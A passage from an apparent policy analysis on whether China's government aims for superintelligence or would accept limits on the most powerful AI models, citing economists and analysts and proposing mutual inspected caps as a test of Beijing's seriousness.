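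| China agreed to an AI dialogue | Explained if it hopes for looser chip controls | Expected |

Overall, Loke's account of the government's priorities fits the documents better. The adoption targets are specific, and a government that expected superintelligence within a few years would have had strong reason to buy every advanced chip it could. But the main documents date from 2025, before the incidents that shifted the debate elsewhere, and the Party may have changed its mind since without saying so.

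The claim that China would accept limits has much less support. Agreeing to talk requires little of Xi, and he has other reasons to do it. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took Xi's warning about risks seriously, but described the people in Chinese technology policy who focus on safety as a minority.

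Chinese companies may race even if the Party does not. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence, and the government has not told it to stop. So even if Loke is right, an American slowdown would not by itself make Chinese developers slow down. Whether Loke is right matters more for a treaty, because a government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals would give up less by agreeing to a cap on the most powerful models.

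Washington could test how serious China is by proposing a limit on both countries, with inspections and without demanding a permanent American lead. Beijing's answer would be better evidence than any study session. The Trump administration opposes such a limit and has not made the offer. China has not made one either. It could also show that it is serious by extending its binding rules to models that companies use only for their own research.
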